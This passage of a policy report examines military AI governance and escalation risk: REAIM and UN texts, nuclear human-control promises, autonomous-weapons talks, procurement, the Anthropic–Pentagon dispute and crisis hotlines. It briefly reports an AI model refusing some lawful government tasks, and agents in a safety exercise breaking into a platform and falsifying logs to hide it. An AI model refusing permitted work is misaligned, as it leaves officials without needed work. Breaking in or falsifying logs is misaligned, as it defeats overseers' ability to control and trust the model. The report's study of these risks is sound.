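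Every text addresses dialogue and human responsibility, but coverage of safety and security is uneven. The UN resolution, which was put to all member states, contains no safety measures. Of the five earlier texts, the Political Declaration emphasizes testing most and calls for it throughout a system's life, and only the Blueprint explicitly addresses attacks on AI systems. The others mostly imply the threat by calling on states to limit access to their data.

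China's position paper is unusual because its main red line concerns deliberate escalation: military AI "shall never be used as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". But governments that start wars generally describe them as defensive, and the rule is too broad for a rival to point to a specific breach.

### What the 2026 text adds

The Pathways to Action is the most practical of the REAIM texts and is meant to turn the earlier principles into procedures. It lists escalation among the risks of military AI, along with miscalculation, bias and loss of control. It recommends that states test each system for its intended uses and record which uses the tests covered. States should also write testing requirements into their doctrine and procurement rules, keep audit trails, report incidents, and train both operators and the commanders above them. The text also suggests that each government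 appoint an official to coordinate responsible use, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

The text is flexible on human intervention. Decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, but how much a person is involved may depend on the setting, the system's function, its technical limits, and the operator's training and fatigue. This allows sensible differences between a logistics tool and a targeting tool, but it also lets each state decide how little involvement is enough.

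Paragraph 23 recommends confidence-building measures to reduce misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation. States could share their national policies and their methods for legal review and risk assessment, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, and visit each other's facilities. The endorsing states agreed only to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Nearly every item is qualified. The measures are "voluntary", they apply "as appropriate" or "where feasible", and states may withhold whatever national security requires.

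The REAIM text goes further on industry than its predecessors. It recommends that states work with companies on user interface design and that they fund research into robustness and interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. It also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial superintelligence. For an operator in a crisis, the interface may matter more than these warnings, since layout and wording can make even a system that only describes the situation alarming.

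The 2023 summit set up an independent commission, which made five core recommendations for governing military AI. The Pathways to Action reflects two of them, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. It includes the recommendations on ethics and international law and on human responsibility throughout a system's life. It leaves out a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. The permanent dialogue is arguably the biggest loss for crisis management, because a summit held every year or two is too infrequent for states to explain an incident soon after it happens.

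### Why fewer states signed

Support for the REAIM texts fell sharply in 2026. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* puts support for each of the first two at about 60 states, while RSIS gives more than 50 for the first and more than 60 for the second. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the new text, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 endorsements by late February, and the host's list, in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had grown to 45 by July.

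Roughly two-thirds of those 45 are European. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states among them. The same three and the United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, so the American withdrawal is the only change among nuclear-armed states. China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but not the Blueprint, and the Pathways to Action is the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States has endorsed.

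Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. Horowitz and Kahn similarly write that smaller states find it hard to endorse principles that a great power might oppose when they are no longer sure of their relationship with it. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations than they had sent to Seoul. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late, when European governments feared that the United States might annex Greenland.

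The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave a different reason, calling the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government would be safer if all accepted limits, but none wants to be limited while its adversaries are not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a text without legal force. If she is right, support fell partly because the text had improved, and governments that had readily agreed to responsible use in general had second thoughts when it began to spell out what that involved.

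Some observers blame competition from the UN, where a parallel discussion of military AI began in 2024. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea, which lead REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions.

None of these explanations comes from the American government. The closest it has come to giving a reason was at the UN in late 2025, when it turned against a resolution on military AI that it had supported a year before. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, American diplomats argued that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and over American forces. That argument applies to international limits in general. If the United States had the same objection in A Coruña, better relations with Europe would not bring it back.

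### Promises about nuclear weapons

The most specific promise about AI in any of these texts concerns nuclear weapons, and it began outside the debate on AI. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper on responsible nuclear practice to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Su and colleagues quote two commitments from it. The three states would maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They would also keep procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. The second commitment addresses time pressure more directly than any measure in SIPRI's comparison of the general texts, although it does not mention AI.

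Later documents did not all include the first promise. The United States put it in the draft of its Political Declaration in February 2023 but dropped it before the launch that November, because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The promise reappeared in the 2024 Blueprint, where Pakistan became the fourth nuclear-armed state to endorse it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons, although it says that it builds on the Blueprint.

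Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore endorsed human control in some form: China, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. But none of the nine voted for General Assembly Resolution 80/23 in December 2025. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

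Differences in wording may explain why three governments opposed a principle they had written themselves. Their 2022 promise covers actions critical to a decision on nuclear use, which leaves room for automation elsewhere in the warning and communications network, while the resolution covers the systems as a whole. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) also opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use, an awkward premise for governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. RSIS offers a simpler explanation, that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone else to set conditions on their arsenals. Both explanations are compatible with a real intention to keep people in charge, though they suggest that these states will make the promise only in their own words.

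States that have renounced nuclear weapons continue to press those that have them. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise nuclear risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

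### The UN discussion of military AI

Resolution 79/239 asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. His report, published in June 2025, drew on 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) note that 73 states had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. They infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on the rest of military AI. The rest includes decision-support systems, which armed forces already use on a large scale.

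In their submissions, states listed miscalculation, unintended escalation and less time for targeting decisions among the main challenges. Many thought the risks especially acute where AI supports decisions to use force. Secretary-General António Guterres urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would decide on nuclear use. He also proposed regional confidence-building measures and recommended that states set up a dedicated process open to all states. Some governments complained that the initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk splitting the debate into separate forums.

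In December 2025 the General Assembly took a small step towards such a process when it adopted Resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as states. These took place on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that they were the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. Participants were there to share perspectives on the Secretary-General's report, as the resolution specified, and had no mandate to negotiate.

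The Security Council has also debated AI, most recently in September 2025 at South Korea's initiative. That meeting was not intended to produce a decision either.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are older and have come closer to producing law. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017.

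Bruun and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 everyone in the group accepted that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits methods of war, applies to these weapons, and that people cannot hand responsibility to machines. Support was growing for a two-tier system that would prohibit weapons nobody could use lawfully and restrict all others. Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They disagreed about whether existing law already requires such control, as Austria and Pakistan argued, or whether such control is only a useful way to comply with it, as the United States maintained.

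States also disagreed about definitions, which would determine how much any new rules covered. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most states wanted to drop it, because it might exempt a weapon that injures people or destroys equipment without killing. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, to exclude guided missiles. Others thought that "select" already implied "identify". The scope matters because an uncrewed vessel that disables a rival's warship could cause escalation even if it kills no one.

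The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. At the convention's review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed launching those negotiations. On 21 November the conference agreed to a weaker plan, under which the experts will spend two years drawing up an instrument and may recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

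The conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

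Even a strong treaty from Geneva would cover only part of the escalation problem. The talks there concentrate on humanitarian law. Escalation comes up more clearly in the General Assembly, whose 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons lists miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the weapons' risks, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Such a ban could prevent accidents in which a border weapon mistakes warning shots for an attack, but it would not cover software that gives a commander bad advice, because the commander then orders the attack.

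### What binds anyone

None of the six texts in the table is legally binding. The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration are statements of intent, China's paper is a proposal, and General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands". The 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States and the understanding between Biden and Xi are political commitments. The decision in Geneva obliges governments only to hold further talks.

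States are bound by older law that applies with or without AI. The UN Charter restricts the use of force, and humanitarian law restricts how states fight. Almost every text in the table repeats that military AI must comply with international law. These passages sound the most like obligations, but they mostly restate existing ones. Complying with the law also doesn't rule out escalation, since an attack on a radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces may be entirely lawful.

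Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 is binding too. It requires all UN members to deny non-state actors any support in obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass laws to that effect. Su and colleagues see it as a precedent for keeping military AI from such groups. AI is harder to control, however, because much of it is software that has civilian uses and can cross borders without a physical shipment to inspect.

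A non-binding text can still lead to binding domestic rules. If a government follows the Pathways to Action and writes testing requirements into its procurement rules, its suppliers have to meet them, whatever other states do. But governments may not do this, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether they have. The Geneva talks could not produce a new international obligation before 2028, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

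## How could wider awareness of the risks reduce escalation, and who has to take part?

Most texts that states have endorsed call for dialogue with companies, researchers and civil society, because no single group knows enough about military AI to judge when it will fail. Companies build much of the technology and know how they trained and tested it, but they rarely know how a headquarters will use it in a crisis. Armed forces know that, but often can't tell why a model goes wrong. Researchers look for failures, and some they find bear directly on escalation. In Payne's games, for example, GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline.

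Governments are the last group in this chain. Officials who misjudge how reliable an AI system is may believe a false warning or ignore a true one. Su and colleagues point out that if the system reports an incoming attack, its output could lead to a nuclear response. Officials who learn of the system's weaknesses before a crisis know which outputs to check and can arrange a second source of information.

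Like most guardrails, awareness does little to restrain a government that wants to escalate. Such a government may even act with more confidence once it knows what its systems can do. Raising awareness can also cause harm, because a list of weak points is useful to an attacker, and a public account of how well algorithms track mobile missile launchers may alarm the states that own the launchers. Some warnings should therefore go only to the people who use the system.

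### What each group can contribute

Suppliers can disclose the limits they already know about, such as the conditions in which a model performs badly, the tests they skipped and the uses their terms rule out. They need to do this outside defence contracts as well as in them. Su and colleagues note that in 2024 the Chinese army built a tool for intelligence analysis and decision support by adapting a language model that the American company Meta had made public. A contract could not carry a warning in that case, so any warning had to be in the model's public documentation.

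Military officers can supply more realistic scenarios than the invented crises in most published wargames. They could tell testers how long a headquarters has to decide, which data feeds drop out first, and which routine movements a neighbouring state tends to misread. Researchers with no product to sell can then run the tests.

Civil society groups usually have less access to the systems, but they can demand explanations in public. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Afina and Persi Paoli expect these groups to contribute transparency, accountability and evidence on humanitarian effects. States without advanced AI have some leverage as customers because they can refuse a system whose limits the maker won't disclose, though small states may have few alternatives. Argüello (2026) of the NPSGlobal Foundation writes that the urgent task for most states will be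 to buy, license and operate military AI without becoming dependent on its suppliers.

### Consultations and a commission

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva, has run much of this dialogue. In March 2024, it and Microsoft held the first Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, with experts from industry, civil society and other fields. Participants chose six areas for further work, including data practices, the human role and destabilisation. UNIDIR would also compile a lexicon showing how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control". Participants did not try to agree on definitions, a problem that had troubled the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in their early years. The lexicon is a modest step that could help prevent disputes, since two governments that mean different things by "control" could each come to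 believe that the other has broken a promise.

A conference followed in 2025, a few weeks before the deadline for states and others to send the UN their views on military AI, so participants could still use what they had heard there (UNIDIR, 2026).

In the same year, South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands organised five regional consultations before the A Coruña summit, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, some of them partly online. Companies, universities and civil society groups took part alongside governments. Each meeting included a tabletop exercise with a fictional scenario. Participants ranked the assurances they would want before buying an electronic warfare system, a surveillance swarm or a decision-support system, then discussed how to respond to an incident. According to Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, the exercise underlined the importance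 of user interfaces, design choices and documentation. Participants across the regions also came to see structured engagement with industry as necessary for putting principles into practice.

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched work on guidelines for companies at the summit. Before the launch, they held a closed-door meeting where industry representatives discussed how others might misuse their products and where assurance falls short (UNIDIR, 2026). The meeting's rules forbid attributing remarks to a speaker, which encourages candour but leaves outsiders with no record of which company knew about which risk. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is still in development and will be voluntary. Contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation.

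The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), the independent commission whose proposals the 2026 summit only partly adopted. It had a chair, 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers, met in five regions and invited outsiders to criticise its draft report. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) mainly argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it. The commission also proposed red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making. Those listed as having commented on the draft include ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom, and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The list names no AI developer or weapons manufacturer, which is a gap in a report that offers guidance to industry.

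### Procurement as a point of influence

A defence ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. In the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that officials and suppliers often settle at this stage how a system can later be used. For instance, they decide how far operators will be able to interpret its output and how the supplier will maintain and upgrade it. The contract also sets out what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for failures. It can turn a principle such as "reliability" into a maximum error rate, a testing protocol or a duty to hand over documents.

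For this to work, Goussac and Boulanin want officials to ask first whether they need AI for the task. They also want ministries to be able to check a supplier's claims independently, with their own experts or through a trusted third party. Ministries would also need to settle how technical findings reach decision-makers.

Pressure to buy quickly makes all of this harder. Ukraine's online Brave1 market lets military units choose from more than 1,000 products and buy them directly. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. Direct purchase brings the maker closer to the user, but it may also remove an office that would have tested the product. The American Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Pentagon policy calls for standard contract clauses on independent testing and performance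 monitoring, but Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how officials can apply such guidance that quickly. In November 2025 the United Kingdom began piloting its AI Model Arena, which tests models against the defence ministry's own benchmarks for reliability, robustness and security.

### How a warning could get lost

Suppose a company's testers find that its language model, when summarising conflicting reports, tends to keep the most alarming one and drop the word "unconfirmed". A defence contractor builds the model into a decision-support system, and an army buys it. Two years later, during a border crisis, a commander reads that the neighbour's missile launchers are moving forward, a claim that came from a single source and that nobody has confirmed.

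| Who has the warning | What they should pass on | Where it could get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's testers | The flaw, how often it occurs and an example | Managers think it minor, or treat it as a trade secret |
| The defence contractor | The same information, with test results for the finished product | The contract doesn't ask for it |
| The procurement office | A requirement that the screen show the source and status of every report | The office has nobody who can test the supplier's claims, or no time to do it |
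| Training staff | A plain instruction to open the original report before acting | The warning is deep in a manual, or the course uses an older version |
| The commander's staff | Their doubts about this particular summary | They have minutes to decide, and nothing on the screen looks wrong |

If the warning is passed along the chain, someone opens the original report and the commander asks for a second source. If it isn't, the commander may put missile batteries on alert. The neighbour has moved nothing and sees only the alert, which looks like preparation for an attack. This is inadvertent escalation, and it can happen even when everyone in the chain does their job competently.

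The warning can also go out of date. Some suppliers sell AI as a service and update it continuously, so a new version may remove the flaw or add another after the army has finished its tests. Developers also need information from the army, but if a unit notices the missing word during an exercise, secrecy rules may stop it from telling the people who could retrain the model.

The procurement office is probably the best place to fix the problem. It can contractually require the supplier to report known failures and announce every new version. It can also require a display that marks unconfirmed reports, which would protect even a commander who has never heard of the flaw. Warnings that rely on training are less certain to work, since people under pressure may not apply what they learned.

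### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, although US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". According to PJ Media's commentary *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. If the company is right, its limit on weapons would help prevent accidental escalation.

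The Pentagon had a different worry about reliability, that Claude might refuse a lawful task when a commander needed it. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. In a crisis, such a refusal could leave an official without a needed assessment. Many people would also want an elected government, not its supplier, to decide which lawful missions its forces carry out.

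In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep contractors from using the company's products. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California rejected one designation in August as invalid and as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited the refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

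*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the court's majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with President Donald Trump opposed it (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs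 Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The ruling could discourage suppliers from speaking up. PJ Media notes that Pentagon officials objected to restrictions Anthropic had stated openly and did not accuse it of secretly compromising Claude. But the court ruled on restrictions, and a company can warn that its model is unreliable for targeting without forbidding that use. The case doesn't show how the Pentagon would treat a supplier that only gave a warning.

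### Has dialogue changed a deployment or a doctrine?

There is little public evidence that wider awareness of the risks has reduced escalation. Afina reports that states in every region described progress since 2024, such as new AI strategies, defence-specific frameworks and better practice in procurement and legal review. She sees this as a sign that sustained regional dialogue has had an effect. However, the states were describing their own progress, and she works for the institute that ran the regional meetings. Governments also had other reasons to write strategies, above all competition with rivals.

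Influence on diplomatic texts is easier to show. In its summit document, REAIM (2026) took note of the Global Commission's report and its emphasis on responsibility by design. SIPRI shared its procurement findings with delegates at the Geneva weapons talks in March 2026, at an event it held with Canada's defence department. Dialogue can also weaken a text. The Political Declaration lost its nuclear promise after the United States consulted its allies.

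The clearest change inside a defence ministry is in the United Kingdom. A 2024 directive requires every defence project that includes AI to follow responsible practices, and each command has since named a senior officer to make sure it complies. Goussac and Boulanin present these steps as carrying out Britain's own defence strategies, so they are weak evidence for the effect of international dialogue. Even after interviewing officials, the two researchers found it hard to establish how states that are speeding up their purchases apply their commitments to responsible AI.

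The Anthropic dispute led the Pentagon to begin removing Claude from its systems. But Anthropic was a supplier that had set limits, and nothing suggests that American forces use AI more cautiously as a result.

The benefits of wider awareness would be hard to observe. If a briefing about the risks leads a commander to check an AI-generated summary, and the crisis fades, the public will probably never hear of it. The case for awareness therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, and nobody has yet measured how awareness affects escalation.

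### Talk, influence and secrecy

Sceptics could object that these meetings lead mainly to further meetings. The 2024 roundtable fed into a conference, and the industry guidelines, which are not yet ready, will be voluntary. Supporters can answer that talks require few resources and that procurement turns general principles into obligations for suppliers, but this depends on ministries following through. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that ministries publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. Publication would be a fair test of whether the talks lead to action, because anyone could see which ministries had done it.

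Another worry is that dialogue gives companies too much influence. Microsoft helped launch UNIDIR's roundtable, helps fund the programme that runs it and contributes to the industry guidelines. Some other contributors to the guidelines have chosen to stay anonymous. Funding alone doesn't show that Microsoft has shaped UNIDIR's conclusions, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that close collaboration on procurement can let industry shape what the military asks for. They also say that newer defence companies such as Palantir and Anduril have pressed for faster procurement.

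The usual reply is that companies already have this influence through sales and lobbying, and that a forum that includes critics at least opens their claims to challenge. This is only partly convincing, because critics who can't examine a system can't check its maker's claims. Independent testing would limit undue influence more than inviting a balanced mix of participants would. UNIDIR could also ask every contributor to agree to be named.

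Secrecy makes wider participation harder. Su and colleagues write that knowledge of nuclear weapon programmes is confined to a few people even within governments, so companies and outside experts are less likely to join discussions of AI in nuclear forces. They add that states would need considerable trust in each other to discuss even protocols for data, let alone the data itself. Outsiders can still advise on general risks and less sensitive equipment. They can also speak more freely about conventional systems, where many pathways to nuclear escalation begin.

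Officials with security clearance could pass warnings between AI developers and nuclear planners. At a UN event on the Global Commission's report, one speaker urged both those responsible for AI policy and those responsible for nuclear weapons to understand the risks where the two meet, according to HCSS, the Hague research centre that served as the commission's secretariat. In the example of the missing word "unconfirmed", a developer could describe the flaw to nuclear planners without learning anything about their systems. The planners could then look for it, but the developer would not find out whether they had.

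## How could rival states keep an AI incident from escalating?

When an autonomous weapon crosses a border or opens fire without orders, the rival can see what it did but not whether a fault or an order caused it. A crewed ship gives the rival a little more evidence, because its captain can answer the radio, stop shooting or turn back for survivors. An uncrewed vessel may continue its patrol, which makes the incident look deliberate. A software fault in one vessel also probably affects every vessel running the same version. If several of them fired on the same morning, it would look like a planned attack.

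The owner may not know the reason either. Its headquarters may have lost contact with the weapon. Engineers may need days to recover the log and work out what happened, and leaders on both sides have to act before then.

India and Pakistan faced a similar incident in 2022, although AI was not involved. On 9 March an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. The two armies have a hotline, but India took two days to explain the incident publicly, blaming a technical malfunction. An Indian inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. Pakistan did not retaliate. But this was a single missile in peacetime, and it killed nobody. Pakistani leaders might have interpreted the same flight differently during a crisis.

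### What a message is worth

A message is evidence of an accident only if a state that had ordered the attack would be less likely to send it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose officials see a 40% chance that a shot was deliberate, and the other government calls to say it was an accident. If an innocent government would make that call 90% of the time and a guilty one 60% of the time, the chance of a deliberate attack falls only to about 31%. If the caller also withdraws every similar vessel from the area, which 90% of innocent callers but only 10% of guilty ones would do, the chance falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a step that would hurt an attacker is stronger evidence of an accident than a call alone.

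A declared red line can help rivals judge whether an incident was deliberate. If a government has said that its uncrewed vessels never fire without an operator's approval, and one fires while its radio link is down, a malfunction becomes a more likely explanation than a deliberate attack. The rival will believe this only if the government has kept to the limit before and the limit is specific, unlike a general promise to keep humans in control.

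States can tell rivals in advance where their uncrewed vessels will operate, how to recognise them and what the vessels do when they lose contact. A rival can check much of this on its own radar, so it has to take little on trust. But the notice has to reach the people monitoring the radar. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

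After an incident, rival states can use hotlines to ask questions and explain what happened. A caller is most persuasive when they admit something embarrassing before the rival discovers it, or tell the rival something it can observe for itself, such as when and in which direction other vessels will turn away.

Rival states can agree on an incident procedure that sets out who calls whom, how soon, what they disclose and what nearby forces do in the meantime. Because the call is required, it looks less like weakness or a trick. If a government has agreed to call within half an hour and doesn't, the other side can infer that it is either in disarray or hiding something.

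A state might also offer the weapon's own log as proof, but the owner or the software itself could have edited it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

### An uncrewed vessel fires on a patrol ship

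Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. In an invented example, country A patrols disputed waters with four armed, uncrewed vessels, one of which has lost its radio link. At 06:00, in fog, a patrol ship from country B turns towards that vessel and switches on a searchlight. The vessel classifies this as an attack and fires without an order from anyone in A, killing two sailors.

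In the version with a channel, officers in both navies staff a direct line day and night. The two sides have also agreed that after any shooting, the owner of an uncrewed vessel will pull back others of the same type.

| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The patrol ship returns fire and sinks the vessel. Its captain reports an attack. | The same happens. |
| 06:30 | B sends two warships. A's headquarters knows only that it has lost a vessel close to one of B's ships. | B's duty officer asks whether A ordered the attack. A's officer has no record of an order, doesn't know the cause and is recalling the other three vessels. |
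| 07:00 | A's commanders conclude that B sank the vessel without provocation. They send the other three to the spot. | B's radar shows the three vessels turning away. B's warships sail, but stop 20 nautical miles short. |
| 09:00 | B's warships see three more armed vessels approaching and sink them. A puts its coastal missile batteries on alert. | Recordings from the recalled vessels show that A's vessel fired first. A tells B before either government speaks in public. |
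| 12:00 | B detects the alert and jams the radar that guides the batteries. A also relies on this radar for warning of a nuclear attack. | Both governments announce the deaths and say that A did not order the shot. B demands compensation. |
| 18:00 | A's leaders have to decide whether B is preparing a much larger strike. | A keeps every vessel of that type in port. B's warships go home. |

Without the channel, an accident leads to inadvertent escalation, and by noon the two countries are in the kind of entangled crisis Acton describes.

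The channel does not help the two sailors or the first vessel. It becomes useful at 06:30, even though A cannot explain what happened. A's officer admits to not knowing the cause, a statement A will not have to retract, and promises a withdrawal that B can watch on radar.

This version could still go wrong. A's officer may need permission to recall the vessels from a minister who may be asleep. The fault that cut one vessel's link may also block the recall, and B would then see three armed vessels still coming after A had promised they would leave. That would be worse than no promise, so the officer should announce a recall only after the vessels have acknowledged it.

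### The record of hotlines and naval agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the previous autumn, messages between the leaders had sometimes taken many hours to arrive. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave each side a written text and time to think.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet leaders could have taken the aircraft as a sign that the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going only to investigate. Hotlines are most useful for this purpose, explaining a movement that the rival can already see, although nobody can show that the Soviet Union would have reacted without the message.

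The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with collisions and mock attacks between the American and Soviet navies. It required captains to keep clear of each other, not to aim weapons at the other side's ships and to use agreed signals. Officers from both navies also met regularly to review incidents. Serious incidents became rarer, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the improvement, but the agreement stayed in force through the much worse relations of the early 1980s.

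The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to contest their right to pass through waters near the Soviet coast. The rules also depend on a crew who can read and answer signals. An uncrewed vessel would have to do this itself, or its operator would have to do it from shore.

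Other lines have failed because one side did not answer. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and for hours senior Chinese officials did not take American diplomats' calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine daily calls.

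The equipment worked in these cases. In 2001 Chinese officials may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position. Beijing has also suspended military talks to show displeasure, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Chinese strategists have long argued that safety arrangements encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast. A new hotline for AI incidents would face the same obstacles unless both governments let duty officers answer without political approval.

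### American and Chinese talks on AI

The talks began unofficially. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together scholars and former officials to discuss AI and national security. In such meetings, which diplomats call Track II, participants can try out ideas that officials can't yet raise, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

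U.S. and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi reached an understanding on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they did not settle what either side would do if it suspected a breach. The official AI dialogue then lapsed for more than two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given the pace of the technology.

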